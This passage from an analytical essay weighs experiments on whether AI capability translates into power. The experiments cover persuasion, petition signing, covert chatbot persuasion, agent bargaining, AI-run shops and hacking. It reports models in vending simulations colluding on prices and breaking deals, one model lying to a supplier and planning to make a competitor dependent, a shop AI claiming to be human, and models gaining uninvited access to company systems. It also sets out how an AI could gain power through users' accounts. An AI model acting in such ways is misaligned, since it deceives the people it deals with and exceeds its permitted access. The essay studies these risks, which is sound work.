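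The AI won mainly because it wrote faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its results were the same as the coached debaters'. In Bostrom's terms, the models' advantage was speed more than quality, as a world champion could have thought of the same arguments.

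Barak and Edelman are partly right, because a leading AI was no better at persuasion than some of the best humans when both had the same number of words and the same time to write them. But an AI can write faster than its human opponents, and its copies can talk to many people at once. The speed advantage may be smaller in speech, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes however quickly they were composed.

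Most of the effect also wore off, so an AI would have to keep talking to people to keep them on its side. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### From opinions to actions

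An AI gains little power by changing people's opinions unless they also act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had an AI ask people in conversation to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other.

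The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and too weak to distinguish from zero in the second. Using facts and evidence was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. An AI that could mix all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but produced signatures mainly among those who already sympathised with it.

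This suggests that an AI seeking helpers would do better to find people who already want something similar, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcaltecs, than to convert its opponents. It also means that we cannot use experiments that measure only opinions to judge how well an AI would recruit helpers.

In the contest with professional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

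Giving a signature or 21 pence is a small commitment, and no participant in these experiments had to take the risks that rulers ask of their supporters. The participants were also strangers to the AI, and the researchers paid them to take part in the conversation. Persuading people under these conditions is a useful skill for a would-be ruler, but building a following requires much more.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

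Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much it matters that people outside an experiment can choose what to talk about with an AI. They built a chatbot with web search, image generation and other common features, and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. Participants who already used another AI could bring a document in which that AI described their preferences. Average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly over the four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

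For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

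| Treatment | Effect on opinions, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of secret persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Eight weeks of secret persuasion by a chatbot changed support for basic income by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. One open conversation had about ten times the effect. The secret persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the secret group had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40 per cent had still seen no mention of it.

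The rarity of these arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received at least one such argument because of the secret instructions. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but changed their minds no more than the others. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a long argument about the subject, and most people never asked for a long argument.

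Participants in the secret group were also somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and somewhat less willing to keep using it. An AI that argued more openly or more often would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could look for secret persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving different answers to the same questions.

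This is the best available evidence on covert mass persuasion by a familiar chatbot, and it supports the sceptics. But the chatbot had deliberately cautious instructions and no special training in persuasion, and the participants knew they were in a study. A more capable AI might be better at working an argument into a conversation about something else. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election if most voters used the same chatbot. But the company running that chatbot would already have given it an enormous audience, so its success would be little evidence of what intelligence can achieve without that kind of head start.

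### Bargaining from an equal start

An AI with money could pay people instead of persuading them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) directly tests whether a more capable model gets more money. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them, each with a budget of $100. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled with each other and closed deals without checking with the employees. In the one market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

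Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used the smaller and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four markets, Opus agents on average sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

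The agents had the same budgets and the models were assigned at random, so the difference must have come from the models. This supports the most modest form of the sufficiency claim, that a superior mind wins from an equal start. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because a fifth of the typical price is a lot for a shopkeeper, but these were friendly deals between colleagues who could not lose much, and both sides were using AI.

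Employees did not notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The employees' failure to notice may matter more than the few dollars involved, because people who don't know they are losing have no reason to resist. An AI could become rich by gaining slightly from each of a million deals without making an obvious enemy.

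### Running a business

Making a profit takes more than skill at haggling. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI running a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first model given the job, ran the shop for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss. At one point the model also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

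The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. By December 2025, the business had mostly stopped having weeks with a loss and had machines in New York and London. But Anthropic had also given the AI better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and a display of what it had paid for each item. Because the models and the tools changed together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence.

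One of the most effective changes was simply to make the AI research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. A second AI, which Anthropic added as chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of this executive. The executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots, so it was little help in correcting the shopkeeper's mistakes.

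The AI was also easy to fool. It was ready to sign an onion futures contract, which American law has banned since 1958, and it offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage. When someone claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for the name a colleague had suggested for the executive, the AI ended up announcing that the colleague was the new chief executive. Anthropic thinks training the models to be helpful made them too eager to please. People still stocked the shelves and approved every purchase, so the AI never had full control of the business.

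Those models are now more than a year old, and most tests of newer ones use simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an AI runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers. Its designer, Andon Labs, also has models compete against each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the latest contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Andon Labs once estimated that a machine without such competitors could make about $63,000 in a year with a good strategy.

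The three models could email each other under false names, and they soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. This is only a game, but it is relevant to the worry that AIs from different companies would work together and leave humans out. The models recognized that they could benefit from an agreement, and at least one recognized that it could also gain by breaking it.

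Some of the strategies looked more like attempts to gain power than ordinary business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate his prices, and that it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Greater ability does not always lead to such behaviour. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, largely stopped using these tactics, which its predecessors had used. Fable 5 was also following instructions that rewarded making money, in a simulation where nobody could sue it.

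An AI could try to earn money as most people do, by working for someone else. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

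GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in these tests, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar scores on standard tests can therefore differ greatly in how well they do work that an employer would pay for. AI can also prove famous theorems and still fall short at ordinary office research, where nobody can check the answer automatically. But an AI could earn money without matching Epoch's staff, by doing large amounts of work at a contractor's level. It would charge much less than a person if it only had to pay for its computers.

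### Access that AI systems have won

An AI gains access when it gets into something the owner did not mean to open to it. The usual way would be hacking. Anthropic was worried enough about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview that in April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. The distinction matters because an attacker needs both skills, while a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it.

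A seven-month lead over the trend is temporary. If the trend held, other leading models would have reached the same level by about November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name, released in September, got the maximum score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, so the benchmark can't show how much better the next model is.

AI models have quickly become better at hacking as they have become more capable. This is stronger evidence for returns to intelligence than anything in the persuasion experiments. But Bostrom's hacking superpower would require an AI to be substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, which now includes defenders with similar models. Epoch's review covered only one model's skill, so it could not show whether an AI attacker would beat those defenders.

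Anthropic, Meta and Google have all confirmed that their models gained uninvited access to real companies' systems during tests in 2026. However, people had set the models' tasks and provided their computers. To turn a break-in into lasting power, an AI would also have to keep its access after the owners found out and began changing their passwords.

### Access that people have given

People have given AI systems far more access than any known break-in has gained. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half. OpenAI's competing agents, Dots, can send email and make purchases through the accounts their users connect. OpenAI suggests using GPT-6 Astra for jobs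 such as filling in online forms, updating a firm's customer records and installing software.

Better models probably get more of this kind of access, because people have little use for an agent that keeps making mistakes. On a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 65.7 per cent of the time and took about 75 minutes. But the number of people who sign up also depends on how many the company can already reach. Meta could offer Muse to its billions of existing users, and a more intelligent agent from an unknown company might have attracted far fewer users than Muse did.

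The ten million accounts belong to separate users, who have each connected an agent to their own affairs for their own purposes and can disconnect it. The agents would become a single force only if they began to act together against their users' wishes, and these figures give no sign that they have. Andon Labs' vending machines show that AI agents can try to coordinate but may not keep their agreements.

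Access to a user's accounts changes what an AI would need to do to gain power. An AI cannot open a bank account or sign a lease on its own, but an agent with a user's passwords doesn't have to, because the bank will treat its payments as the user's.
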